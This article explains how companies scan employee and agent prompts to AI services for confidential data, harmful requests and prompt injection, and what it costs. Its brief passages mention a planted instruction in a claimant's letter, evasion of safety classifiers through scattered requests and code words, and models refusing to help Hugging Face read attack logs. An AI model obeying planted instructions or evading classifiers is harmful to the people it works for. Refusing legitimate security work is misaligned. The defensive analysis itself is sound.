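The first four can stop a prompt before it leaves. An audit interface normally shows a conversation only after the provider has received it.

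To use a decrypting proxy, the company installs its own certificate on every device. The proxy can then pose as the website, read the prompt, encrypt it again and pass it on. Some programs accept only the provider's real certificate and cannot connect through the proxy, so the company has to exempt them from inspection or do without them. The proxy also becomes an attractive target for attackers, because it holds everyone's traffic in readable form.

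Developers deliberately send their programs' requests to a gateway, so it needs no such disguise. *LLM-Redactor* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes a small gateway that runs on the developer's machine. A coding agent sends its requests to a local address, and the gateway edits them before forwarding them to the model. The insurance company could put a gateway in front of its claims assistant, but would still need an extension or a proxy for the other AI services its staff use.

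### Personal accounts and approved tools

In Netskope's data for 2025, 47% of people using AI at work used personal apps, down from 78% a year earlier. The share using accounts managed by their employer rose from 25% to 62%. Since 9% used both, 38% used only personal apps. In Netskope's July 2026 report, 14% used both, which suggests that many people keep a personal account after their employer gives them another one. Netskope thinks the company versions lack some of the convenience or features that staff want.

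Personal accounts are hard to control because they often use the same website as company accounts, so blocking the address would block both. Some providers let a company's proxy add a marker to each request so that the service refuses logins from accounts outside the company's workspace.

Staff also leak data through tools their employer has approved. The security company BlackFog commissioned a survey of 400 security decision-makers at British and American companies with more than 500 employees, and 47% said sensitive data had been exposed through an AI tool. Coker (2026), in *Half of Security Leaders Report Sensitive Data Exposure Through AI Tools*, reports that 77% of these incidents involved an approved tool. BlackFog's chief executive, quoted by Mitchell (2026) in *BlackFog warns approved AI tools expose sensitive data*, instead describes the 77% as a share of the affected organisations,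 or about 145 of them. On that reading, an organisation with twenty incidents would be counted even if only one involved an approved tool. Companies also watch approved tools more closely, so they are more likely to notice exposures there. The survey is still a good reason to keep inspecting prompts after approving a tool.

### Patterns and checksums

The detectors that need the least computing power look for text in a fixed format, as secret scanners do. A pattern for card numbers might match any 13 to 19 digits, with or without spaces. Many order numbers would match too, so the scanner applies the Luhn test, a check designed to catch typing errors. Starting from the right, the scanner doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. If the total is divisible by 10, the number passes.

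| Digits in the prompt | After doubling and subtracting | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4012 | 8, 0, 2, 2 | 12 |
| 8888 | 7, 8, 7, 8 | 30 |
| 8888 | 7, 8, 7, 8 | 30 |
| 1881 | 2, 8, 7, 1 | 18 |

The total is 90, so Marta Lindqvist's card number passes. If the handler had typed 2 as the last digit, the total would have been 91 and the number would have failed. About one in ten random numbers passes, so the test removes roughly 90% of false matches.

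A filter that discards numbers failing the Luhn checksum also discards real card numbers that somebody has mistyped or partly hidden. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026) describe a detector they built at Cisco that relies on context instead. It flags a number if the text presents it as a card number, even if it fails the checksum, and ignores a number that passes if the text calls it an order number. Other software can apply the checksum afterwards.

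Presidio, a widely used open-source detector that Microsoft originally developed, found none of the 23 card numbers in *PIIBench* (2026), a collection of test data from several sources. Strict checks may be the reason, because Presidio discards card numbers that fail the Luhn test, and invented numbers in test data often fail it.

Patterns protect little of the rest of the prompt. Agyemang and colleagues tested them on 1,300 artificial texts and counted an item as leaked if four consecutive characters of it got through. With patterns alone, 81% of personal details and 52% of secrets leaked.

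### Matching against the company's own data

The insurance company already knows its customers' names, so it can search for them. It calculates a hash of each name and policy number and gives the scanner only the hashes. The scanner hashes the words and word pairs in each prompt and looks for matches. It would find "Marta Lindqvist" but miss a misspelling unless the company had prepared for it. Common names cause false alarms, so a company may require two matches from the same record, such as a name and a policy number. That rule would let this prompt through if the card number was not in the record. Thieves who stole plain hashes of card numbers could recover the numbers by hashing every possibility, so the company should mix a secret key into each hash.

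Document fingerprints work on longer passages. The scanner divides a confidential document into overlapping runs of, say, five words, hashes each run and stores some or all of the hashes. It hashes each prompt the same way and measures how many runs match. A copied sentence of 12 words contains eight such runs. Replacing one word in the middle changes five of them, but the other three (38%) still match, so light editing doesn't defeat the method.

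If the company has fingerprinted its billing program, fingerprint matching will detect the 40 copied lines but miss the sentence about the Leeds office, because the handler wrote it in their own words. Public benchmarks are of little use for judging either method, since both depend on a company's private data.

### Models that read the context

A name recogniser can find names that are not on any list. One recent example is OpenAI Privacy Filter, a free model that can run on a laptop. According to *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026), it sorts sensitive text into eight categories, including private people, account numbers and secrets. For every token, it estimates the probability of each of 33 labels. Each category has four labels, which mark the start, middle or end of an item, or an item one token long. The remaining label marks tokens that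 are not sensitive. A second step then picks the most likely valid sequence of labels, in which, for example, the end of a name must follow its start.

OpenAI started with a small language model that predicted the next token. It replaced the model's output layer, let the model read the text on both sides of each token, and trained it on labelled examples. Some of the examples were public and others were artificial, and a GPT-5 model supplied any missing labels.

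These models rely heavily on nearby wording. When a phrase such as "my home number" came just before a phone number, the filter found 92% of the numbers. It found 57% when the phrase came just after and 32% when there was no such phrase.

A company can give a general language model a policy in ordinary language, for example that nobody may disclose an office closure before the announcement. This makes it the only detector here with a reasonable chance of catching the sentence about Leeds. It costs much more to run, so companies often use it only on prompts that a cheaper detector has flagged. In this example, the card number would trigger the first detector, but a prompt that mentioned only the closure might never reach the language model.

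| Method | Card number | Customer's name | Source code | Office closure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pattern and checksum | Yes | No | Only a key inside it | No |
| Hashed records | If on file | If spelled as on file | No | No |
| Document fingerprints | No | No | If fingerprinted | Only if copied |
| Name recogniser | Usually | Usually | No | No |
| Language model with a policy | Usually | Usually | Probably | Possibly |

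The last entry is the least certain, because none of the benchmarks here tests for confidential plans. The closest benchmark is a set of 200 texts by Agyemang and colleagues that identify people by implication, such as a finance chief whose wife works for a competitor. Pattern matching combined with a name recogniser left at least part of the identifying description in place 95% of the time.

### How much the detectors find

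*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) compared five detectors on 1,000 artificial records, which were in 25 languages and contained 51 types of personal data. The most sensitive types included health, religion, criminal offences and dates of birth.

| Detector | F1 on all data | Recall on the most sensitive data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Presidio | 20% | 7% |
| GLiNER, a small model that looks for any type the user names | 32% | 42% |
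| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 51% | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 77% |

Presidio has no rule for many of the 51 types, so its score mainly shows how much a standard installation leaves out. Presidio also found only 2% of shortened details, such as "J. Smith", compared with 84% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The language models may do worse on real prompts, because artificial text tends to state a person's religion or illness plainly.

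Recall alone can make a detector look better than it is. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) found that Presidio caught 75% of the personal details in tutoring sessions, but that only 25% of its flags were correct, because it mistook ordinary numbers for identifiers. An insurer's spreadsheets could cause the same errors.

Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested the filter independently on 32 datasets. Its results varied a great deal between kinds of text:

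| Text | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General artificial personal data | 86% | 85% |
| Customer support | 46% | 84% |
| Financial documents | 64% | 49% |
| Medical consultations | 32% | 82% |

The medical precision is understated because that dataset counts only details about the writer as personal, so a correctly identified doctor's name is scored as a false alarm. De Bourcy and colleagues retrained the filter on a tenth of the dataset, which also includes legal questions, and its F1 score rose from 55% to 96%. Much of the original error therefore came from different definitions of personal data. Uppala also found that an older, general-purpose model could outperform the filter on one English dataset after training on about 500 labelled examples. A company could label that many of its own prompts in a few days.

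Hsu and Berlin's results depend just as much on definitions. They set each detector to raise a false alarm on at most 0.1% of real chatbot conversations for each type of data, so the total across 12 types could reach 1.2%. On one dataset, their detector found 92% of social security numbers under their own labels and 24% under the original ones, from the same output. The original labels often count a string as an identifier when nothing in the sentence shows what it is. In a sample of disputed cases across five types of data, the judgements of two language models from other companies matched Cisco's labels about 70% of the time.

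Cisco's detector had a recall of at least 96% for card numbers in the same dataset under either set of labels, while its two rivals had a recall of between 42% and 69%. All three had a recall of at least 97% in another dataset. A buyer should therefore ask which dataset a recall figure comes from.

### Languages other than English

The Cisco detector found 97% to 100% of card, tax and social security numbers in six European languages, but only 65% in Hindi and Telugu. *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection* (2025) covered 13 combinations of language and country. A hybrid system built for the types of data in the test had a recall of 61%, compared with 44% for language models without special training and 36% for name recognisers.

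Reported scores for OpenAI's filter vary widely. Uppala measured an F1 score of 3% in Ukrainian and 4% in Farsi, and advises against using the filter for non-Latin scripts. De Bourcy and colleagues report OpenAI's own figures of 90% in Russian and 88% in Arabic. The languages differ, but the test texts probably matter more. Uppala used a general test of recognising people's names, including many public figures, whom the filter is supposed to ignore. Even in English, the filter scored only 40% on that test. OpenAI used artificial text that it generated itself, which is probably too easy.

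In another of OpenAI's tests, with a clue before each item, recall was still lower in the other languages (between 71% and 82%) than in English (96%). An insurer whose customers write in Turkish or Hindi should test its detector on those languages before relying on it.

### Requests for harmful help and planted instructions

Prompt scanners also check for risky content. An employee might ask a model to write a convincing fraudulent email. A claimant might try prompt injection by sending a letter with a hidden instruction for the assistant to approve the claim.

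Developers usually start by writing a policy that defines each kind of harm and gives borderline examples. They then collect prompts, often adding artificial ones, and have people or a language model label them. The harmless examples should include some that look alarming. For example, a claims handler investigating a suspicious fire has good reason to ask how arsonists start fires. The developers train a model to score new text and choose the score above which it raises an alert.

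Hsu and Berlin followed much the same procedure for personal data. They used GPT-5 Mini to label 1.12 million examples from 77 datasets according to their written definitions. Training the classifier then took 25 minutes on four graphics processors. A company that changes its policy can therefore retrain a small classifier quickly, but it has to relabel the examples first.

*GLiNER Guard* (2026) describes a family of small models, with about 145 to 209 million parameters, that can each screen for both safety and privacy problems. The full system still uses fixed rules to detect card numbers, email addresses and access tokens.

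Planted instructions need different treatment from harmful requests because the same words can be normal or suspicious depending on who wrote them. "Forward the file to this address" is normal from an employee but suspicious in a claimant's letter. The scanner should therefore check each document or tool result separately, before the software combines it with the user's request. A gateway can do this because it receives the parts individually.

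To test a classifier for harmful requests, developers measure its recall on labelled attacks it has not seen and its false-positive rate on ordinary traffic. To test for planted instructions, they can hide commands in documents and count how often an agent carries them out. Determined attackers can usually get some requests past any such classifier by repeatedly rewording them. False alarms can also block legitimate work, as in July, when commercial models refused to help Hugging Face read its attack logs.

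### Block, redact, warn or record

Blocking a prompt keeps the data inside the company, but it also stops the employee's work. The handler with the duplicate charge still has to write the letter and might retype the prompt on a personal phone, where the company can't see it.

Netskope found that 90% of organisations block some AI apps entirely, and that the average organisation blocks ten. It considers the policy effective because the number of AI apps it tracks grew fivefold in a year, while the number in use at an average organisation rose only from six to eight. Blocking probably explains only part of that difference, because most employees would never have tried most of the new apps anyway.

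A warning gives the employee a chance to reconsider before sending a prompt. Warnings suit doubtful cases because the employee has information the scanner lacks, such as whether the Leeds closure is still secret. No study cited here measures how often warnings change what people send.

Recording prompts doesn't stop data from leaving, but it helps a company investigate later. In BlackFog's survey, 62% of respondents could identify which users or departments were sending data to AI tools, but only 48% had any record of the types of data sent. The records also need protection, since they may contain the same sensitive data.

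A written policy alone is weaker than any of these. Almost every organisation surveyed had a policy on AI use, but 35% had no technical means of enforcing their written rules about what staff must not put in prompts.

The right response often depends on the type of data, so a detector that finds an item but mislabels it can lead to the wrong response. Hsu and Berlin describe a card number in a German sentence that one detector labelled as a tax number and another as a phone number. A company that blocks card numbers but only records phone numbers would have let it through if it had used the second detector.

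### What redaction does to the answer

Redaction lets the employee carry on. The tool could change the start of the sample prompt to "Write to PERSON_1 and apologise for charging her card CARD_1 twice". The model can still write the letter, and the tool puts the real details back into the reply. Agyemang and colleagues keep the list of replacements only in memory and discard it after each request, so that it can't become another source of leaks.

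*On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues, 2026) compares five models' scores on the same questions with and without placeholders. With placeholders, the average score of the best model, Qwen2.5-72B, fell by 6.9 percentage points over 11 benchmarks. The loss would have been about 3 points without one benchmark, in which models answer questions from retrieved documents. GPT-4o mini's score on that benchmark dropped from 80% to 32%.

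The type of replacement had a large effect on accuracy. On a set of reasoning puzzles, GPT-4o mini scored 73% with the original text and 70% with numbered placeholders, which let it tell people apart. It scored 58% when the tool replaced each name with a general category and 52% when it replaced every item with the same blank. Telling the model that the text was anonymised did not help.

Some of the damage came from hiding details that didn't identify anyone. In a question about eclipses, the tool replaced "Earth" and "Sun" with placeholders, and the model chose the wrong answer. In another, it hid two exchange rates, and the model answered that the euro had fallen when it had risen. A claims assistant would have similar trouble comparing two repair bills if the tool hid the amounts.

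*Redakto* (2026), which presents another redaction tool, found that redacted texts were usually about as useful as the originals. This is compatible with Deußer and colleagues' results, since most of their benchmarks also showed small losses. The models in their study date from 2024, and newer ones may handle placeholders better. For the claims assistant, the poor result on retrieved documents matters most, because its main job is looking things up in company files.

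A tool could do less harm by hiding only the details that the question doesn't need. *PII-Bench* (Shen, 2026) found that even advanced models struggle to judge which details those are, especially when a text mentions several people. Additional training seems to help. In *CAPID* (2026), it raised a small Llama model's accuracy at this judgement from 51% to 93%.

Another option is to answer simple prompts on a local model and redact only the rest. In Agyemang and colleagues' test, redaction with patterns and a name recogniser leaked 15% of personal details, in whole or in part. Adding a local model and a step that rephrased the text reduced this to 0.6%. Most of the improvement came from answering 94% of the prompts locally, with a model of three billion parameters. A model that small would be good enough for an apology letter, but probably not for a complicated liability question.

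### Files and images

A scanner must convert a file to text before inspecting it. It can't read a password-protected archive and may overlook a hidden sheet in a workbook. Conversion can also break lines in the wrong places. When de Bourcy and colleagues split items across lines, OpenAI's filter still had a recall of 81% but a precision of only 45%, partly because it mistook pieces of web addresses for people's names.

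The filter finds far fewer phone numbers when no words beside them identify them. This is a problem in spreadsheets, where the heading "phone number" may appear only once, above a column of 5,000 numbers. The filter can compensate by attaching the column heading to each cell before checking it.

To inspect photographs and screenshots, the scanner first needs text-recognition software, and it may miss any word the software misreads. screenpipe's *pii redactor* is a model made for text from computer screens. Its makers say this text is short and gives little context, so detectors trained on chat miss many identifiers in it. They are promoting their own product, but their explanation fits OpenAI's results on missing clues.

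### Long conversations

People may become less careful as a conversation goes on. *Chatbot Confessions*, a study of chatbot conversations that users had shared, found that 60% of the private disclosures in longer conversations came in the last quarter. A company that checks only the first few messages to save money would miss most of these disclosures.

Messages that are harmless individually can also identify someone when combined. An employee might mention a customer's town in one message, her job in the next and her rare illness an hour later. *Early Detection of Re-Identification Risk in Multi-Turn Dialogues* (Lee, Park and Son) addresses this by adding up the evidence about each person as the conversation continues. This requires the scanner to store earlier messages, and therefore more personal data.

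Most detectors can read only a limited amount of text at once. Perplexity's *pplx-pii-masking*, a model for finding personal data in conversations, reads up to 4,096 tokens, so a scanner has to split anything longer. It also gives each conversation a single sensitivity score, which could help with details that are revealing only in combination. Its example program turns on trust_remote_code, so a company should review the detector's Python files as carefully as those of any other model.

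OpenAI's filter accepts 128,000 tokens, but each processing step relates a token only to the 128 tokens on either side of it. De Bourcy and colleagues tested the filter with conversations in which a user gave an account number a code name and revealed the number much later. The filter missed more numbers as the distance between the code name and the number increased.

### Agent traffic

In BlackFog's survey, 56% of respondents said AI agents acting for employees fell outside their existing controls. A browser extension can't inspect prompts from a coding agent that runs in a command window, so a company needs a gateway, a proxy or software on the device.

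An agent repeats much of its earlier text in every request, so one customer record can trigger the same alert a hundred times. The scanner can avoid this by checking only new text, but it then has to keep a record of anything in the older text that could help it assess the new text. Warnings are also less useful for agents than for human users, since there may be nobody at the screen to read them. If the scanner blocks a request, the agent may try another way to finish its task.

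Redaction can damage the agent's work. If the scanner replaces a password in a settings file and the agent saves the file, the program that uses it will stop working unless the scanner restores the password first. The scanner therefore has to restore the original values in the agent's commands and file changes as well as in its replies.

Detectors are fairly good at finding secrets in code. OpenAI's filter had a token-level recall of 97% and a precision of 75% on a collection of real and fake credentials. Detectors are much worse at recognising code that is confidential for other reasons, such as internal project names and database layouts. In Agyemang and colleagues' test, which included both secrets and other confidential code, 59% of the sensitive items in code leaked at least in part after redaction with patterns and a name recogniser. This fell to 31% when local answers and rephrasing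 were added. Source code is the most common type of data in the policy violations that Netskope records, at 42%. The insurance company can probably protect its code better by limiting which folders an agent can open than by removing the sensitive parts from the agent's requests.

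## The arithmetic of inspecting millions of prompts

A prompt detector misses some confidential data and raises some false alarms, and in a large organisation both kinds of mistake happen thousands of times a month. The organisation can count its prompts and test its detector on labelled examples, but the base rate, the share of prompts that contain confidential data, is the hardest number to find.

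### What the published rates measure

Most months, the security company Check Point publishes the share of business prompts that carry a high risk of leaking sensitive data. *Risky GenAI use and ransomware see a rise in cyberattacks* (Gibson, 2026) reports Check Point's figure for October 2026 as 2.9%, or about one prompt in 35. Another 12% contained information that might be sensitive. The high-risk share was 2.3% in August and 2.5% in September, so it appears to be rising steadily.

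The rise looks less impressive next to earlier figures. Check Point Research (2025) also reported one in 35 for November 2025, and later one in 30 for January 2026. Its *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), published in July, reports that the rate doubled from 2% to 4% over the previous year. The fall from 4% to 2.3% by August probably reflects a change in the customers, the detector or the definition more than a sudden improvement in employees' habits. The rate also varies by industry, and reached 5.91% in business services.

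Netskope counts how often people send data to AI apps against their employer's rules. The average organisation had 223 such incidents a month in 2025, and the top quarter averaged 2,100. Dividing 223 by the typical 18,000 prompts a month gives about 1.2%, less than half of Check Point's October rate.

The gap is wider for individual users. Check Point's average user sent 91 prompts in October, 2.9% of which would be 2.6 high-risk prompts per user. In Netskope's data, only 3% of users broke a rule in a given month. If 3% of Check Point's users had sent all the high-risk prompts, each of them would have sent about 88, almost as many as the average user sends in total. The two companies are evidently counting different things. Netskope can only count a violation where a rule exists, and half of the organisations in its data had no enforceable data protection rules for AI apps.

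The violations Netskope counted doubled in a year while prompts rose sixfold, so violations per prompt fell by two thirds. Netskope takes this as a sign that many leaks go undetected. The counts are also consistent with people using AI for more everyday tasks, which would make a larger share of prompts harmless.

A third security company, Zscaler, found more than 410 million violations involving ChatGPT in 2025, 99% more than the year before, according to *Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year* (Palmer, 2026). Zscaler's data covered 989.3 billion transactions with AI services of all kinds, but a transaction is not the same as a prompt, so we can't calculate a comparable rate from this count.

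All of these figures are the output of detectors, which flag some harmless prompts and miss some bad ones. With *r* for recall, *f* for the false-positive rate and *b* for the base rate, the share of prompts a detector flags is

flagged share = *rb* + *f*(1 − *b*).

Very different base rates can produce the same 2.9%. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would flag 2.9% of prompts if 2.1% were bad. One with 50% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate would flag the same share if 5.6% were bad. A detector that wrongly flagged 2.9% of harmless prompts would produce that figure even if nobody had leaked anything. The same doubt applies to Check Point's finding that longer prompt injections approached 1% of observed prompts in May 2026, because many detectors have a false-positive rate of about 1%.

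### From error rates to alerts

An organisation that sends 1.4 million prompts a month, enough to put it in the top 1% of Netskope's customers, averages about half a prompt a second around the clock, or just over two a second if staff send them all in working hours. Speed is not much of an obstacle. *Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, 2026) tested detectors for attacks on websites and found that a small language model running on a laptop took 21 milliseconds per request. At that rate, one laptop could check more than 40 short prompts a second.

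The number of alerts is a bigger problem. This example assumes a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and a reviewer who needs three minutes per alert. These values are illustrative, not measurements of any product. Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is *rb* divided by the flagged share.

The table uses two base rates. One treats Check Point's 2.9% as if it were the true rate, and the other assumes one prompt in 10,000 is bad.

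| Per month | 2.9% bad | 1 in 10,000 bad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad prompts | 40,600 | 140 |
| Bad prompts caught | 36,540 | 126 |
| False alarms | 13,594 | 13,999 |
| Total alerts | about 50,100 | about 14,100 |
| Precision | 73% | 0.9% |
| Review time | about 2,500 hours | about 700 hours |

The detector raises almost the same number of false alarms in both cases because nearly all prompts are harmless. When bad prompts are rarer, reviewers spend more than five and a half hours for each one they find. The organisation would need four or five full-time reviewers to catch 126 bad prompts.

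Which column applies depends on what the organisation counts as bad. If any customer's name counts, a rate of about 2.9% is plausible, and redacting names automatically or warning the sender would be better than spending time reviewing 50,100 alerts by hand. If the organisation is looking for something much rarer, such as an employee copying out the customer database before resigning, the right-hand column is closer.

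Raising recall does little for precision when bad prompts are rare. Even 100% recall would raise the detector's precision only from 0.9% to 1%. For half of its alerts to be correct when one prompt in 10,000 is bad, the detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.009%, or one false alert per 11,000 harmless prompts.

A smaller organisation can manage the false alarms from the same detector. If the insurance company sends 18,000 prompts a month, it will get about 180 false alarms, which take nine hours to review. Netskope's average is 223 incidents, and at this volume a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would produce most of that number from harmless prompts alone.

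### Adding a costly detector

A cascade reduces false alarms by having a second, more compute-intensive detector check whatever the first one flags. Suppose the first detector flags 98% of bad prompts and 3% of harmless ones, and the second flags 95% of the bad prompts it receives and 1% of the harmless ones.

A bad prompt has to get past both detectors before it raises an alert, so the cascade's recall is 0.98 × 0.95, or 93.1%. Its false-positive rate is 0.03 × 0.01, or 0.03%. If checking a prompt costs 1 unit with the cheap detector and 100 with the costly one, the average cost is

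cost per prompt = 1 + 100 × (share passed on).

| Per month | 2.9% bad | 1 in 10,000 bad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts passed to the costly detector | 80,570 (5.8%) | 42,133 (3.0%) |
| Bad prompts caught | 37,799 | 130 |
| False alarms | 408 | 420 |
| Precision | 99% | 24% |
| Review time | about 1,910 hours | about 28 hours |
| Average cost per prompt | 6.8 units | 4.0 units |

In the rare case, review time falls from 700 hours to 28, and the organisation catches slightly more bad prompts. The cascade costs four times as much as running the cheap detector alone, but a twenty-fifth as much as running the expensive one on every prompt.

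Kisielewicz and colleagues give a rule for when the costly detector accounts for most of the bill. If the cheap detector passes on a share *e* of the traffic, the costly one takes up more than half of the bill once it costs over 1/*e* times as much per item. When *e* is 3%, that threshold is about 33 times. If the costly detector costs 100 times as much, it accounts for three quarters of the bill, so passing on fewer prompts would save more than finding a less expensive first detector.

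The assumed 1% false-positive rate for the second detector may be optimistic. The first detector has already wrongly flagged every harmless prompt that reaches the second, so these prompts are harder than average to classify. If the second detector wrongly flagged 10% of them, it would raise about 4,200 false alarms, precision would fall to 3%, and review would take 216 hours.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

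Anthropic has published some of the most detailed measurements of a cascade on live traffic. Its classifiers stop people from getting Claude's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This task differs from finding confidential data, but the same arithmetic of cost and volume applies.

The original system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for prompts and another for replies. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that this system added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of production traffic. Attackers also exploited the separation by scattering a harmful request across a long, innocent-looking prompt, or by having the model answer in code words that the reply classifier could not interpret without the prompt.

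Anthropic responded with an exchange classifier, which reads each part of the reply together with the prompt. It was harder to fool but cost 50% more to run than the pair of classifiers it replaced. The researchers then put a classifier about a third of its size in front of a newer version. The small classifier passed about 10% of traffic to the larger one and accounted for about 77% of the total cost. This matches the cost formula, since 1 unit for the small classifier plus 10% of 3 units for the larger one is 1.3 units, of which the small classifier's share is 77%.

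In the final system, a linear probe replaced the small classifier. A language model computes large sets of internal numbers, called activations, as it processes text. A probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds the results to score each token. Because the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token for a probe on a medium-sized model, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

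A single odd token could cause a false alarm, so the system averages the scores over recent tokens. If the average passes a threshold, a larger classifier examines the exchange, and the final score combines both opinions:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Combining them works better than using either alone, partly because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

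| System | Relative computing cost | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 test attacks | Production traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate classifiers, rebuilt for comparison | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in a cascade | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier in a cascade | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier, but the cascade accounts for only part of that saving. Moving from the exchange classifier to the two-classifier cascade cut compute by a factor of 5.4, and a factor of 3 within that came from updating the larger classifier.

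Anthropic ran the final system alongside live traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic. About 0.9% of escalated exchanges were therefore flagged, close to the 1% assumed in the worked example. At 1.4 million prompts a month, the same rates would mean 77,000 escalations and 700 flags.

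The evidence on security is weaker than the evidence on cost. Testers made about 198,000 attempts to break the final system and found one serious weakness. If they had found serious weaknesses at the same rate as in the two-classifier cascade, the expected number would still have been fewer than two, so this result doesn't show that the probe made the system harder to break. The tests also don't measure recall on live traffic, because nobody knows how many harmful exchanges the system missed.

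The insurance company could not use this design for prompts to Claude or ChatGPT, because outside customers can't see those models' activations. It could add a probe to an open-weight model running on its own servers. For other models, it would need a small separate classifier to screen prompts first, so the two-classifier cascade is the fairer comparison.

### What the cheap detector never passes on

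*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's two-threshold cascade for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe clears prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than using either detector alone, though the margins of error were wide. The paper also mentions a saving of about 98% compared with running Flash on every prompt. That figure probably describes a setting that sends fewer prompts to Flash, because running it on 8% of prompts of average length would cost about 8% as much.

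A cascade cannot catch a bad prompt that its first detector has confidently cleared, and this can easily happen with long prompts. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on short prompts and tested them on attacks hidden in very long ones. A basic probe, which averaged its scores over the whole text, missed 99% of the attacks because the harmless text outweighed them. A probe that used the score of the most suspicious short stretch missed only 3%, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts. A company that tests its detector only on short messages would not notice this problem until staff started uploading whole folders.

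Unfamiliar content causes similar failures. Kisielewicz and colleagues trained ModernBERT, a small language model, on several types of web attack but left one out. They allowed it to flag 5% of harmless requests. It flagged nearly all path traversal attacks, which reach for files outside a website's folder, when its training had included them, but only 50% to 81%, depending on the training run, when they were left out. Its wrong classifications often had high confidence scores.

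Jev, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability, did much better on these attacks without special training. The researchers projected both results onto a site that receives ten million requests a day, 10,000 of them unfamiliar attacks. Each day, Jev would wrongly clear 248 of these attacks and ModernBERT 6,509. But Jev would raise about 31,000 direct false alarms a day, compared with 2,700 for ModernBERT.

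Saving money on the first stage of a cascade can undo the benefit of a good detector behind it. When Kisielewicz and colleagues put a traditional set of rules in front of Jev, Jev had to check only a fifth of the harmless traffic, but the share of recent attacks that reached the final check fell from 98% to 73%.

### Before, during or after the answer

To keep data from leaving, a company has to inspect each prompt before sending it, so the employee has to wait. In the worked cascade, most prompts wait only for the first detector, and about 3% also wait for the second. Someone who sends 91 prompts a month would notice a longer delay about three times.

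Some of those delays can be much longer than the average. *Cost-Aware Hierarchical Multi-Agent Ransomware Detection and Family Attribution* (2026) describes a malware detector that sent 31.1% of its cases to a language model. The average decision time rose from 0.11 to 6.6 seconds, and the slowest 5% of cases took at least 22.8 seconds, up from 0.22. The cost roughly doubled, while the F1 score rose by only 0.004. An organisation should therefore measure how much the more expensive detector improves results before making people wait for it.

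Inspecting a reply as the model writes it is suited to catching harmful content. Anthropic's exchange classifier checks the reply in batches of tokens and can stop it partway. This doesn't protect confidential data in the prompt, which the provider has already received. It can also stop a harmful reply too late. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), a probe cut the estimated success rate of attacks on a model from 8.27% to 0.56%, but an attack counted as blocked if the probe flagged it at any point before the reply ended. By then, a chat window that shows each word immediately might already have displayed the harmful part.

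Inspecting prompts after they are sent causes no delay, so the company can run a slower, better detector overnight. It can't retrieve the data, but it can revoke a leaked key or ask the provider to delete a conversation. The insurance company could check for card numbers and customer records before sending a prompt, since those checks take milliseconds, and check for vaguer categories such as business plans afterwards. Checking afterwards would be the wrong choice for a plan whose disclosure would do serious damage within a day.

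Some companies save money by inspecting only a random sample of prompts. Sampling is a good way to estimate how common bad prompts are, but it does little to stop them, because a company that inspects 1% of its prompts will find, on average, at most 1% of the bad ones. In the rare case, that is at most 1.4 of the 140.

### Agents that resend everything

A rate of half a prompt a second is misleading for agents, because their prompts can be very long. 1.4 million prompts contain 700 million tokens if each is 500 tokens long, and 70 billion if each is 50,000. At Jev's price of $0.042 per million tokens, reading them would cost about $29 a month in the first case and $2,940 in the second, and a large language model would cost far more.

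*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) gives a formula for what it costs to monitor an agent's task with a language model. In simplified form, it is

cost = (input price × tokens read) + (output price × verdicts per check × tokens per verdict × checks).

The tokens read depend on how much the monitor reads again. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps and adds 1,000 tokens at each:

| What the monitor reads | Total tokens |
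| --- | --- |
| Only the new text at each step | 100,000 |
| The whole conversation at every tenth step | 550,000 |
| The whole conversation at every step | 5,050,000 |

Reading everything at each step costs about 50 times as much as reading only the new text, and that cost roughly quadruples when the number of steps doubles. However, reading only the new text can miss a task that looks harmful only as a whole. Asking the monitor to explain its reasoning before each verdict also raises the cost, because it can make the output 10 to 100 times longer.

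Caching reduces the computation needed to read the same text again. The software stores the model's intermediate results for text it has processed, and reuses them as long as the beginning of the text has not changed. Cunningham and colleagues rely on this to check a reply repeatedly as it grows. A company can also store a detector's verdict on each file under the file's hash, and look it up when an agent sends the file again. It has to discard the stored verdicts whenever it changes the detector or the policy. It also needs to check the combined text separately, because two files that are harmless on their own can reveal sensitive information together.

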